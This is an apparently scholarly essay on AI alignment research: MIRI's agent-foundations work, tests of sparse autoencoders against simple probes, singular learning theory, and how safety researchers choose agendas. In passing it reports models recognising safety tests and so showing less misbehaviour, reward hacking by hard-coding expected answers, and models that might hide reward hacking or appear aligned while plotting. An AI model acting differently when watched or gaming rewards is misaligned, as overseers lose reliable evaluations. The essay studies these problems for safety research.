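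Wentworth added that if the prediction failed, people would probably discover that the cell was using the resources for something they had not yet understood. Another participant objected that a failure would then not count against the theory. Wentworth replied that this explanation was also a prediction, and that it would be a serious blow to expected utility theory if biologists examined the exception and found no hidden benefit to the cell.

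Wentworth's reply resembles the astronomer's suggestion that an unseen planet explains a strange orbit. It is legitimate and gives people something to look for. But an unseen planet has a definite mass and position, while "something useful" could be almost anything, so biologists could keep looking for a very long time. To make the test fair, he would have to say which benefits count and how long the search should last.

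Even if the theory succeeded completely with bacteria, Ngo's doubt about AI would largely remain. Natural selection has acted on bacterial metabolism for billions of years and selected against waste. Developers train AI systems differently, and the disputed claim is that this training will also produce agents that pursue goals consistently. The objector similarly said that a theory can be true and still not suit a new subject. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that critics must then name a difference between the two cases and show why it matters, instead of asking for a record of predictions. I think the burden of proof is Yudkowsky's, since he wanted to extend the theory to AI.

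### Natural abstraction as a stepping stone

Wentworth defends his own main research differently. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different kinds of mind, human and artificial, will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is organised. The exact positions of the molecules in a gas have almost no lasting effect on anything far away, but its temperature and pressure do, so any mind that wants to predict the gas's effects has reason to use those two concepts. If human values depend on concepts like these, people might be able to find the same concepts inside an AI system and refer to them when specifying its goals.

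Wentworth thinks that work on natural abstraction may lead to a better paradigm for alignment, though he does not claim that natural abstraction is itself the right one. That possibility is a reason to pursue the programme without accepting its present ideas, so its worth does not depend on whether they are true. Physicists had similar reasons for working on Bohr's model of the atom.

Supporters of almost any agenda could offer the same defence, because nobody can rule out that a mistaken idea will lead to a good one. Bohr's model also gave exact numbers, so physicists learned where it went wrong and what a replacement would have to explain. Wentworth's programme would deserve the comparison if its failures were equally informative. They might be, because people don't have to wait for a more advanced AI to test whether separately trained neural networks learn the same concepts.

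### After MIRI changed course

By the time of these arguments, MIRI had lost confidence in much of its own research. In 2017 it had begun new lines of work, which were separate from its published work on agent foundations but had a similar purpose, and it kept most of the results private. MIRI's leaders had been more excited about these projects than about agent foundations, but at the end of 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on them and said its research leaders were looking for more promising paths.

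In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication now took priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more capable than people. It stopped supporting its agent foundations team later that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience.

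MIRI judged that nobody would solve the theoretical problems before the deadline, but it did not say that it had been wrong to think them important. On that view, its bet failed partly because AI advanced faster than the theory, and a halt would give the theory more time. A critic can answer that the reviewers warned in 2016 that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning succeeded quickly, so MIRI and its funders knew they were taking this risk.

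Others have continued the research on a small scale. Vanessa Kosoy, whose draft was among the five results in the 2016 review, is developing a theory of agents based on the mathematics of learning. In 2025, Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell published a theorem about two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. It gives conditions under which one agent's variables must be a function of the other's, so that translation between them is possible. The theorem still applies when the conditions hold only approximately, which matters because nothing in a real neural network is likely to satisfy them exactly.

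Researchers at AI companies have also proved results of this kind. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices. The theorem holds however the agent works inside, which is the kind of generality the prediction argument needs. But it assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, and it doesn't show which goals the agent will adopt.

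## Interpretability research and the tests that changed its direction

Researchers in agent foundations have had theorems but few systems to try them on. By contrast, researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, can read and change every number in the networks they study. But for years they had no agreed way to tell a correct explanation from one that only looked right. In 2025 some of them tested their main tool against much simpler methods, and several changed what they worked on as a result.

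### Concepts as overlapping directions

Every layer of a language model produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called *activations*, for each word or piece of a word the model reads. Researchers had hoped that each number would stand for one concept, but most respond to several unrelated things. In 2022 a team at the AI company Anthropic developed an explanation called the *superposition hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, the list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a network can represent a concept as a direction in that space. It can fit in more concepts than there are dimensions by letting the directions overlap.

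For example, a network can represent three concepts in two dimensions as three arrows of equal length from one point, each at 120 degrees to the others. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the reading along its own arrow is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5. The network can set negative readings to zero and recover the right answer. If two concepts are present together, both at strength 1, their arrows partly cancel and the reading for each falls to 0.5. This packing therefore works well only if few of the concepts are present at a time.

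A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo the packing. It is a separate, simple network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns each list of activations x into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from f as well as it can:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

loss = |x − x̂|² + α × (sum of the features in f)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the loss small. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once, with a weight α that the researchers choose. Each column of V is a candidate for one of the network's concept directions. The researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. To find out what a feature stands for, they collect the texts that activate it most and describe what those texts have in common, or ask a language model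 to do so.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) presented his team's work on superposition as the foundation for the rest of interpretability. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made larger sparse autoencoders one of its two main goals. But nobody could check the autoencoders' features against the concepts a language model really uses, because nobody had a list of those concepts. Researchers instead measured how well an autoencoder reconstructed the activations, how few features it used at a time, and how readable those features looked. The first two were easy to calculate and improve, since they were close to what the training already optimised.

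Researchers could not tell from any of these measures how much they understood. A perfect reconstruction would have been impressive, but nobody could say what it meant to reduce an error that remained well above zero. Readability could also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that an autoencoder could use most of its features for particular pairs of words, which are easy to describe, but rely mainly on a few unreadable features that are active much more often. It would still score very well on average readability because each feature counts equally.

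Early in 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. The resulting features had automated readability scores similar to those for trained models. The features probably reflected patterns in the text, some of which survive passing through a random network. Readable features are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder reveals how a trained network works.

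### Tests against simpler methods

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that if the features were real progress, they should help with some task that people could describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose *probing*, which means training a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a text has some property. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran most of their tests on Google's Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

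Each autoencoder probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The competing probes applied logistic regression and four other standard methods, including nearest neighbours and a small neural network, directly to the raw activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared so many methods that some autoencoder probe was bound to win on some task by luck. They therefore imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on one set of examples and then applies it to a fresh set, and asked whether she would do better with autoencoder probes among her options. Under ordinary conditions, she would choose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average score would be slightly lower than without them.

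The researchers had expected autoencoders to help more under difficult conditions, where relying on a few meaningful features might keep a probe from learning accidental patterns in the data. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, sets with 95% of the examples sharing the same label, and sets in which up to half of the labels might be wrong. They also changed the test texts, for instance by translating them. The autoencoder probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions, and they beat the best competitor on only 2.2% of the datasets.

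An Anthropic team had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. That team had combined information from every word of the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same as the Anthropic team on 60 of their datasets, autoencoder probes won 19.6% of the time. The figure fell to 8.7% when they gave the raw activations a better method of combining words. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong alternative to compare against.

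In one of their failures, the task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", and one feature seemed to stand for exactly that. It scored 0.99, where the score is the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, and 0.5 is guessing. The feature's label was accurate for the texts people had looked at, but the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it scored 0.64 on French translations.

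The tests also let researchers check whether progress on the older measures had led to better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, many of them intended to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. The newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

In a parallel study published in March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including disguised ones. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others that came from different sources and used different disguises. Some of the test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to copy out a dangerous request in capital letters.

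An ordinary linear probe, which reads the activations along a single direction, scored 0.999 on the new prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new kinds, so the autoencoder had discarded information that mattered for recognising harm in unfamiliar forms.

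The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. A probe could have relied on question marks as a shortcut. The team corrected this, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues also found faults in datasets using autoencoders, but they could find the same faults with simpler methods.

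Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority because other groups had also reported failures, for example at removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and clear successes were rare. They kept the tool for exploration. Both studies are more convincing because people who had invested in autoencoders carried them out. Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, was the senior author of both.

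### Starting from a task

Later in 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team gave up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main aim. Researchers should now start each project from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and find a *proxy task*, a measurable task on present models that would show progress towards that goal. They should try the simplest methods first and invent new ones only when those fail. They may also follow their curiosity, but should set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they think they have learned.

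The team's main cautionary example is sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and concluded that it would have progressed much faster if it had judged them by their performance on tasks. Its example of success is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations that was associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better.

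Understanding one aspect of what a network does was enough to repair a broken safety test. But a proxy task can mislead researchers. A lie detector might do well in tests by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss any model that deceives more carefully. Google DeepMind tells researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal.

The approach may also end some good projects too early. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, before finding a direction in the activations that might make models harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the team had started by looking for a task, and suggests that the team can take the risk of exploring because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. A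 commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what his theory would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both can be right, since a field can need a few people who work without a task even if most would do better with one.

### The case for full explanations

Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several", and does not ask everyone to stop pursuing it. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued for pursuing it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He gave two reasons. The first is that very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour, so a model that behaves well because it is plotting something may pass the same tests as one that is simply well behaved. The second is that future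 AI will differ greatly from present models, and if people don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working.

Gao agrees that a field needs measurable progress, and thinks his own has ways to measure it. Researchers can replace a feature's real activity with the activity its description predicts, and see whether the model performs worse. They can also disable everything outside a *circuit*, the part of the network that supposedly explains a behaviour, and see whether the behaviour remains. He says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest such tests, so researchers use weaker tests and gradually raise the standard.

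A test that every method fails cannot help anyone choose between methods, so for now researchers have to compare them with weaker tests. Those tests show some progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple language skill by a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter test. But the team trained new models to be simple inside, and such models are easier to explain than ones already built for another purpose. Gao expects others can extend the method to existing models.

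A commenter replying to Gao questioned whether full understanding is a coherent aim. A capable AI system contains much of the detail of the world it has learned about, and no person can hold all of it in mind. The commenter could not see how the aim differed from the pragmatic approach if it was only to give better-supported answers to particular questions. The commenter still wanted people to pursue most of the ambitious agendas, partly because they are more likely to apply to future systems.

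Anthropic has continued to look for general structure inside its models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues introduced the *Jacobian lens*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. It finds these directions by calculating how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. The most active directions give a short list of words that describe what the model is processing.

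The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears partway through. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect what the model reports more than the rest of its representation does. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder, then swapped one part or the other for that of a different concept. The new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the first part, but in only 5% when they swapped the remainder, although the remainder accounted for about 93% of the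 representation's variance.

The researchers got their most striking result by testing a prediction. If a model's silent reasoning runs through things it might say, then training it to say something different in one situation should change how it acts in another. They interrupted the model partway through tasks with questions such as which principles it should be considering, and trained it only on good answers. The model then behaved measurably better on tasks without interruptions. When the researchers removed the directions that had become active after training, most of the improvement disappeared.

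This is still far from a full explanation. The lens directions active at any moment account for at most a tenth of the variation in activations, and the basic method covers only concepts the model can express in a single unit of vocabulary. The evidence also comes from the company's own researchers working on its own models, though they have released code so that others can try the method on open models.

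### Hard core or protective belt

The failed tests counted mainly against one tool, the autoencoder. The hard core of the programme is that networks represent concepts as directions, that these directions overlap, and that people can explain a network's behaviour in terms of them. To predict that autoencoder probes would win, researchers also had to assume that autoencoders find the right directions and that a probe built from a few of these would generalise better than one free to use any direction. Either assumption could be false even if the hard core is true. Smith and colleagues admitted afterwards that they no longer knew whether even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data.

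Some of the evidence shows a fault in the autoencoder itself, because information about harmful intent was present in the activations but missing from the reconstruction. The linear probe's success even gives some support to the first part of the hard core, since a single direction was enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. That support is limited, because the direction might be a mixture of many concepts that happens to separate them rather than a unit the model uses.

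There was also some doubt about the hard core. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model contains a definite set of "true concepts" for any tool to find. If it doesn't, better autoencoders will never converge on one, which would explain the persistent reconstruction errors and the fading gains from new designs, though a poor tool would explain them too. Joshua Engels and colleagues had found in 2024 that some models represent the days of the week as points round a circle, which takes two dimensions. Supporters can accommodate this by allowing a concept to occupy more than one direction, but that changes the hard core slightly.

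The Jacobian lens is the better reason to think that autoencoders were replaceable. It does not use them, and it led to a new prediction that came true, which Lakatos would count as progress. Gurnee and colleagues describe its directions as a subset of those that the superposition hypothesis assumes. But their results would hold even if most of the other directions did not exist. The success therefore supports the claim that some important concepts have directions, but it is little evidence about whether people can break down the whole network in this way.

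Google DeepMind abandoned complete reverse-engineering because it judged the aim too distant to be the best use of its researchers' time, not because a test had refuted it. This was a decision about what to pursue. Gao knows of the same failures but makes a different bet about which research is worth pursuing.

### Predictions from singular learning theory

Singular learning theory reached neural networks by another route. The Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it from the late 1990s as a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. Its central quantity is the *learning coefficient*, λ, which is low when a solution still works after many small changes to the parameters. Such a solution is simple in the sense that it doesn't need precise settings. For a learner that follows Bayes' theorem and has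 seen n examples, the theory compares solutions roughly by

score = n × average error + λ × ln n

and the learner favours the lower score. Suppose that a crude solution has an average error 0.01 higher than a precise one, but a learning coefficient 20 lower. The crude solution has the better score until 0.01n exceeds 20 ln n, which happens at about 20,000 examples. The learner should then switch quite suddenly. The theory thus predicts that learning will proceed in stages, from simple and less accurate solutions to complex and more accurate ones.

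This was a definite prediction about something researchers could measure, and research on sparse autoencoders had never produced one. But developers train neural networks by repeated small corrections, not by Bayes' theorem, so applying the theory to them requires a further assumption. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found that training did move through such stages in the small network that Anthropic had used to illustrate superposition.

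In 2025 Liam Carroll and colleagues studied small networks, similar to language models, that learned to solve a family of regression problems. When the training problems were moderately varied, the networks first learned a general method and later replaced it with one specialised to the problems they had seen. The theory's explanation is that the specialised method was more accurate on those problems but more complex, and the estimated learning coefficients were consistent with this. Other researchers had already observed the switch, so the theory succeeded in explaining a known fact that Watanabe had not built it to fit.

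The theory also implies that a network with a lower learning coefficient should be easier to compress, since its parameters can be stored less precisely. Einar Urdshals and colleagues tested this in 2025 on Pythia, a set of openly available language models. Their estimates of the coefficient tracked how far they could compress the models, and in some cases the relationship was linear. In January 2026 George Wang and Daniel Murfet used the theory to calculate which training data to emphasise to produce a chosen internal structure. In a small language model, they could speed up or delay the formation of a circuit that continues repeated patterns. In a bracket-matching task that two algorithms could solve perfectly, they could choose which algorithm the network learned.

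In earlier experiments, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimated complexity of a network fell during some stages of training, which does not fit the simple account. Researchers cannot calculate λ exactly for a realistic network, and their estimates depend on how they sample nearby parameter settings. In 2025 Rohan Hitchcock and Hoogland compared sampling methods on simplified networks for which the true value is known. Some methods did well, but nobody has proved that they will be reliable on ordinary networks.

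Most of these tests were run by a small group of researchers who work on the theory, and most used small models. They show that the theory can predict facts about training, but they seldom show whether it does better than a simpler method on a practical task. In one exception, Philipp Alexander Kreer and colleagues used the theory's methods in 2025 to predict how a model would change if it were retrained on different data, and reported results at least as good as those of the best existing techniques. No comparison as large as the one with 113 probing tasks has yet tested whether the theory can help people find or prevent dangerous behaviour in a large model.

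## How AI safety researchers choose an agenda in practice

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its reasons for changing direction. Few researchers publish their reasons, so we know much more about what people in AI safety work on than about why they chose it. Counts of papers, people and grants show what they work on. Interviews and essays explain why, but people may misremember their reasons, and those who write about their choices may not be typical.

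### What people work on

Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series, covers the twelve months to the end of November 2025. It sorts alignment papers, forum posts and tweets by research agenda, keeping about 700 of more than 2,000 links. Adding up the review's figures gives 202 outputs for interpretability, 183 for evaluations of what models can and will do, and 65 for theory, including 10 for agent foundations. Some outputs appear under more than one agenda. The largest single entry, with 57 outputs, is attacking current models to see how they behave.

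The review lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, and only 3 on the pragmatic interpretability that Google DeepMind now favours. The DeepMind team had reported its disappointing test results in March 2025, so researchers did not quickly leave the area when one prominent group expressed doubts. But papers take months to write, and the team announced its broader change of direction only as the review period ended.

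Estimates of how many people work on each agenda are rough. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people, most of them at AI companies, work full-time on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training on its outputs. It estimates that between 2 and 20 work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, put the total for technical AI safety in 2025 at about 600. He would probably class most of the iterative alignment work as ordinary product development, since otherwise it would make up nearly the whole field.

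People disagree about what counts as AI safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the view that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI. They argue that this conflicts with how many researchers and organisations use the term, which they often reserve for catastrophic harms. Arb uses a narrower definition that leaves out misuse, policy and several other topics.

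They also admit that they spent only about two hours on each entry and mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people can already write a paper about. An agenda that consists of conversations and private notes will therefore look smaller than it is. In one entry, a commenter found three listed outputs with correct links but invented titles, apparently written by a language model. The totals are good enough to show that interpretability produces several times as many papers as theory, but not to rank an agenda with 11 papers above one with 9.

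### What researchers say deserves work

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists about research priorities by having them rate the importance and tractability of 105 research areas. Each specialist rated only some areas, so every area received fewer than 53 ratings. The specialists represent the field only if those who answered resemble those who didn't, which depends on how many the researchers invited and who declined.

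Tests for particular dangerous capabilities, research on how abilities emerge as models grow, and oversight of AI agents were among the most promising areas in the *Expert Survey*. This agrees fairly well with what researchers work on, since Arb's review lists 34 outputs on capability evaluations. But the agreement is hard to interpret. Specialists may work on evaluations because they think them promising, or they may think them promising because they and their colleagues know how to do them. A ranking that rewards tractability will also place an important problem low if nobody knows how to start on it.

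An older set of interviews, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), allowed longer answers. Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, asking each which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, how, and whether it could backfire. He also asked them to rely on their own picture of the world and not defer to others. That is a sensible way to collect independent opinions, but it hides how far deference had shaped the interviewees' choice of work.

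### Mentors, employers and funders

Many newcomers choose a mentor before they choose an agenda. At MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, applicants usually apply to work with particular mentors, on topics close to the mentors' own. The supply of mentors therefore limits what newcomers can try. In 2024, 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes answered a survey, and 78% of those were working on alignment. Alumni who had left the field may have been less likely to reply. The figure also doesn't measure whether people stayed with their mentor's agenda. To measure a mentor's influence, someone would have to record what applicants, including those MATS rejected, wanted to study beforehand and what they studied a few years later.

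Employers influence the choice by deciding whom to hire. In 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people in the field about what staff safety organisations needed. It distinguished "connectors", who turn vague theoretical ideas into new agendas, from "iterators", who run experiments and refine them. Empirical teams mainly wanted iterators. The interviews describe demand for staff, but they are consistent with the count of 500 people in iterative alignment, whom companies pay for work that also improves their products. The count doesn't show whether people took these jobs because they believed in the agenda, because the jobs were available, or both.

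Funders can name the topics they want, which gives researchers with matching ideas a reason to apply. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on them within five months. The UK's AI Security Institute followed in July with a £15 million fund for alignment. But funders choose the areas partly by asking researchers what is promising, so a call for proposals may reflect researchers' opinions as much as it shapes them. If most rejected applicants dropped their topics, that would be better evidence that funding determines which agendas researchers pursue.

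Open Philanthropy also paid for Arb's review, which newcomers use to learn their options. One funder therefore now supports both many of the agendas and a widely used guide to them, though that doesn't make the review's counts wrong.

### Access to models

Some agendas need AI systems that most researchers cannot access. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, less than a decade ago anyone with a handful of graphics chips could train a language model, so a university laboratory could have made the breakthroughs that led to GPT. Academics can still study models whose parameters the developer has released. Both large tests of sparse autoencoders used such models, as did most of the work on singular learning theory.

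Other experiments require a company's cooperation. Researchers at Anthropic have retrained an unfinished version of one of the company's leading models, which nobody outside the company could have done. Access plainly affects the choice of agenda here, even without a survey, because people who lack it can't do the experiment. It is less clear how many people would have chosen such experiments if everyone had access.

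### Personal fit and theories of change

Career advisers often tell people to consider their own abilities and tastes. The summary of 80,000 Hours' interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* recommends choosing by personal fit when estimates of impact are noisy. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. The advice is reasonable. If a researcher can't tell whether one agenda is worth twice as much as another, but knows she would work twice as fast on the second, she has better reason to choose the second.

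However, a researcher's fit with an agenda partly reflects their training. If a field recruits mostly machine learning engineers, machine learning agendas will fit most of its recruits. Even if each of them chooses sensibly, the field may end up with few people who could work on anything else.

Supporters of an agenda usually give a *theory of change*, an account of the steps by which their work would make AI safer. For the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, Arb's compilers wrote one for each agenda they could. In the theory for weak-to-strong generalization, researchers find better ways to supervise a more capable model, track whether these fail as models improve, and then use what they have learned to keep stronger systems aligned. In the one for pragmatic interpretability, they build tools with "immediate, measurable impact" on problems such as detecting hidden goals.

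Nearly every agenda has a theory of change, so having one is no reason to choose that agenda over another. It is more useful to ask which steps of the theory people can check soon. In both of these examples, researchers can check the first step with present models, but neither account includes a way to find out that the last step had failed before it mattered. Researchers also sometimes write the theory of change after choosing the work, so it can be more a justification for outsiders than a record of what persuaded the researchers themselves.

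### Trust in other people's judgement

A newcomer can't examine dozens of agendas herself, so she has to rely partly on people who already know them. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes four channels through which ideas spread in the field at the time: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. It shows how a person could absorb the community's view of what matters along with its advice on where to work. It doesn't measure how many people changed agenda because of any one channel.

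Karnofsky (2016) describes in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* how his trust shifted. When he met MIRI's supporters in 2007, he felt unqualified to judge their ideas. MIRI had few endorsements from people with relevant expertise, which he took to mean that the experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to explain. In 2012 he published what he thought was the main objection.

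After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning. He found that most of their colleagues had no real objection to concerns about advanced AI but weren't interested in them. He expected machine learning researchers to ignore or dismiss Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but it attracted serious attention, and nobody in the field used the argument he had expected. He concluded that no established discipline was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, so he could infer very little from experts' silence.

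He also decided to give more weight to arguments that effective altruists took seriously, because they had thought about the subject the longest. That is sensible when choosing whom to talk to. But people who spend years on a subject have usually already decided that it is important, and if they mostly read one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers. Open Philanthropy ran into this difficulty when it reviewed MIRI's research and found that the advisers it trusted most still disagreed.

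### Karnofsky on feedback loops

The same essay explains why Karnofsky became willing to support work that gives no quick sign of success. In 2007 he thought that intellectual reasoning alone was very unreliable, and that people reached good ideas mainly through *feedback loops*, by trying something, seeing how it went and adjusting it. He helped found GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their results, partly to give charities better feedback. Research on the risks of advanced AI looked to him like a clear case of reasoning without feedback.

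Several things weakened this view. He and his colleagues reviewed a hundred claimed philanthropic successes and found that many had turned out much as planned, with little feedback along the way. Bell Labs and the American defence research agency DARPA had produced important inventions with little competition or accountability. He also thought Enlightenment thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham had followed simple arguments to unpopular conclusions and been right surprisingly often. When he visited charities whose results were hard to measure, he saw fewer problems than he had expected.

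Karnofsky considered whether these examples were just the few successes among many failed attempts. He doubted it, because so many successes came from a few large foundations, and because many of the scientists he read about had made several discoveries. His reasons only partly answer the worry, since we still read Bentham largely because later generations came to agree with him. The examples still refute the claim that good work *always* needs feedback, which is close to what Karnofsky had believed.

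Even after changing his mind, he still thought that feedback loops were powerful and that many effective altruists gave them too little weight. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that his new views had contributed to a significant shift in the organisation's approach. Over the following years, Open Philanthropy became the field's largest funder. In his case the stated reason matches the observed choice, though he reported the reason himself and several of his opinions had changed at once.

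In his interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky said the field had changed. Around 2016, he recalled, alignment researchers had no AI systems capable enough to be interesting, so they theorised, and funders had "no idea how our work was going". Now, he said, people could set themselves a technical problem and find out whether they had solved it. He had expected little from alignment research when he funded it, but now wanted to "shovel people into it, shovel money into it".

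One of Karnofsky's examples is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing what the user wanted, such as by writing the expected answers into a program. Developers can tell the model during training that such tricks are acceptable, then tell it the opposite when people use it. Training is then less likely to teach the model to disobey. This apparently works to some extent, and developers can measure how much. Karnofsky concedes that a method could also reduce visible reward hacking by teaching a model to hide it. He thinks current models are too unreliable to hide it well, but this will become less reassuring as they improve.

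Karnofsky therefore first argued that good feedback was not essential, and later became enthusiastic because it had become available. These views are consistent, but the second depends more on his own situation. As is clear from the interview, he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and he warns that he now sees less of the field than he did as a funder. Most of the projects he lists are ones that an AI company has reason to want.

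### The streetlight argument

Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, worries about quick feedback. *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem*, which he published in December 2024, compares most of the field to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his account, newcomers flinch from the problems that might decide whether humanity survives because they can't see how to begin. Those who turn to easier problems get results, which bring them attention, jobs and students, so the number of people working on those problems grows even if nobody decides that they matter more.

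Arb counted few outputs on theory and many on attacking and measuring current models, as we would expect if Wentworth is right. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also matches agendas to a list of core alignment problems. It finds 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only 6 that address the difficulty of making a capable system accept correction or shutdown (*corrigibility*). But a review that mostly captures legible work would show a similar pattern even if many people were working on other things. The counts also don't show that the neglected problems are the important ones, which is the part of Wentworth's charge that his opponents dispute.

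Searching for lost keys under the light can be the right choice, even if they are probably elsewhere. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they are under the light and a 95% chance that they are somewhere in the dark. One person would find them 90% of the time if they were under the light, but only 1% of the time if they were in the dark. She should search under the light, where her chance of success is 4.5%, compared with 0.95% in the dark. A second person should then search in the dark, because that would add 0.95 percentage points to the chance of finding the keys, while searching under the light as well would add only 0.45. So Wentworth needs to show only that the easier research is already crowded and that another person could achieve something elsewhere, not that the easier research is worthless.

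Methods developed on easy problems sometimes extend to harder ones, as they did for the early investigators of temperature. The joke also leaves out this possibility, because its light stays in one place. Wentworth expects few AI safety methods to extend this way because he thinks the central difficulties will appear only in much more capable systems. People who disagree with him about that can reasonably disagree about the agenda.

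His remedy is to recruit people with the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who might be able to start on problems that others can't. He offers no controlled evidence that such recruits would choose differently. They would also need jobs and recognition, so the same rewards would presumably influence them.

### Whether the field is pre-paradigmatic

Wentworth had earlier advised people in a pre-paradigmatic field to spend a lot of effort explaining their approach, because he thought such discussion was a necessary step towards a paradigm. Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, objected that this misreads Kuhn. He argued that a field accepts a paradigm because it solves a few problems that the whole group already regards as acute, not because researchers explain their views to one another until they all settle on an average.

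Kwa therefore recommends finding out which problems very different kinds of researchers consider important, then solving one with one's own method. He names five such researchers, from Nate Soares of MIRI to David Bau, an academic who studies the insides of neural networks. A success that impressed all five would meet a standard that no single school in this divided field controls, and would show that something in the method was right.

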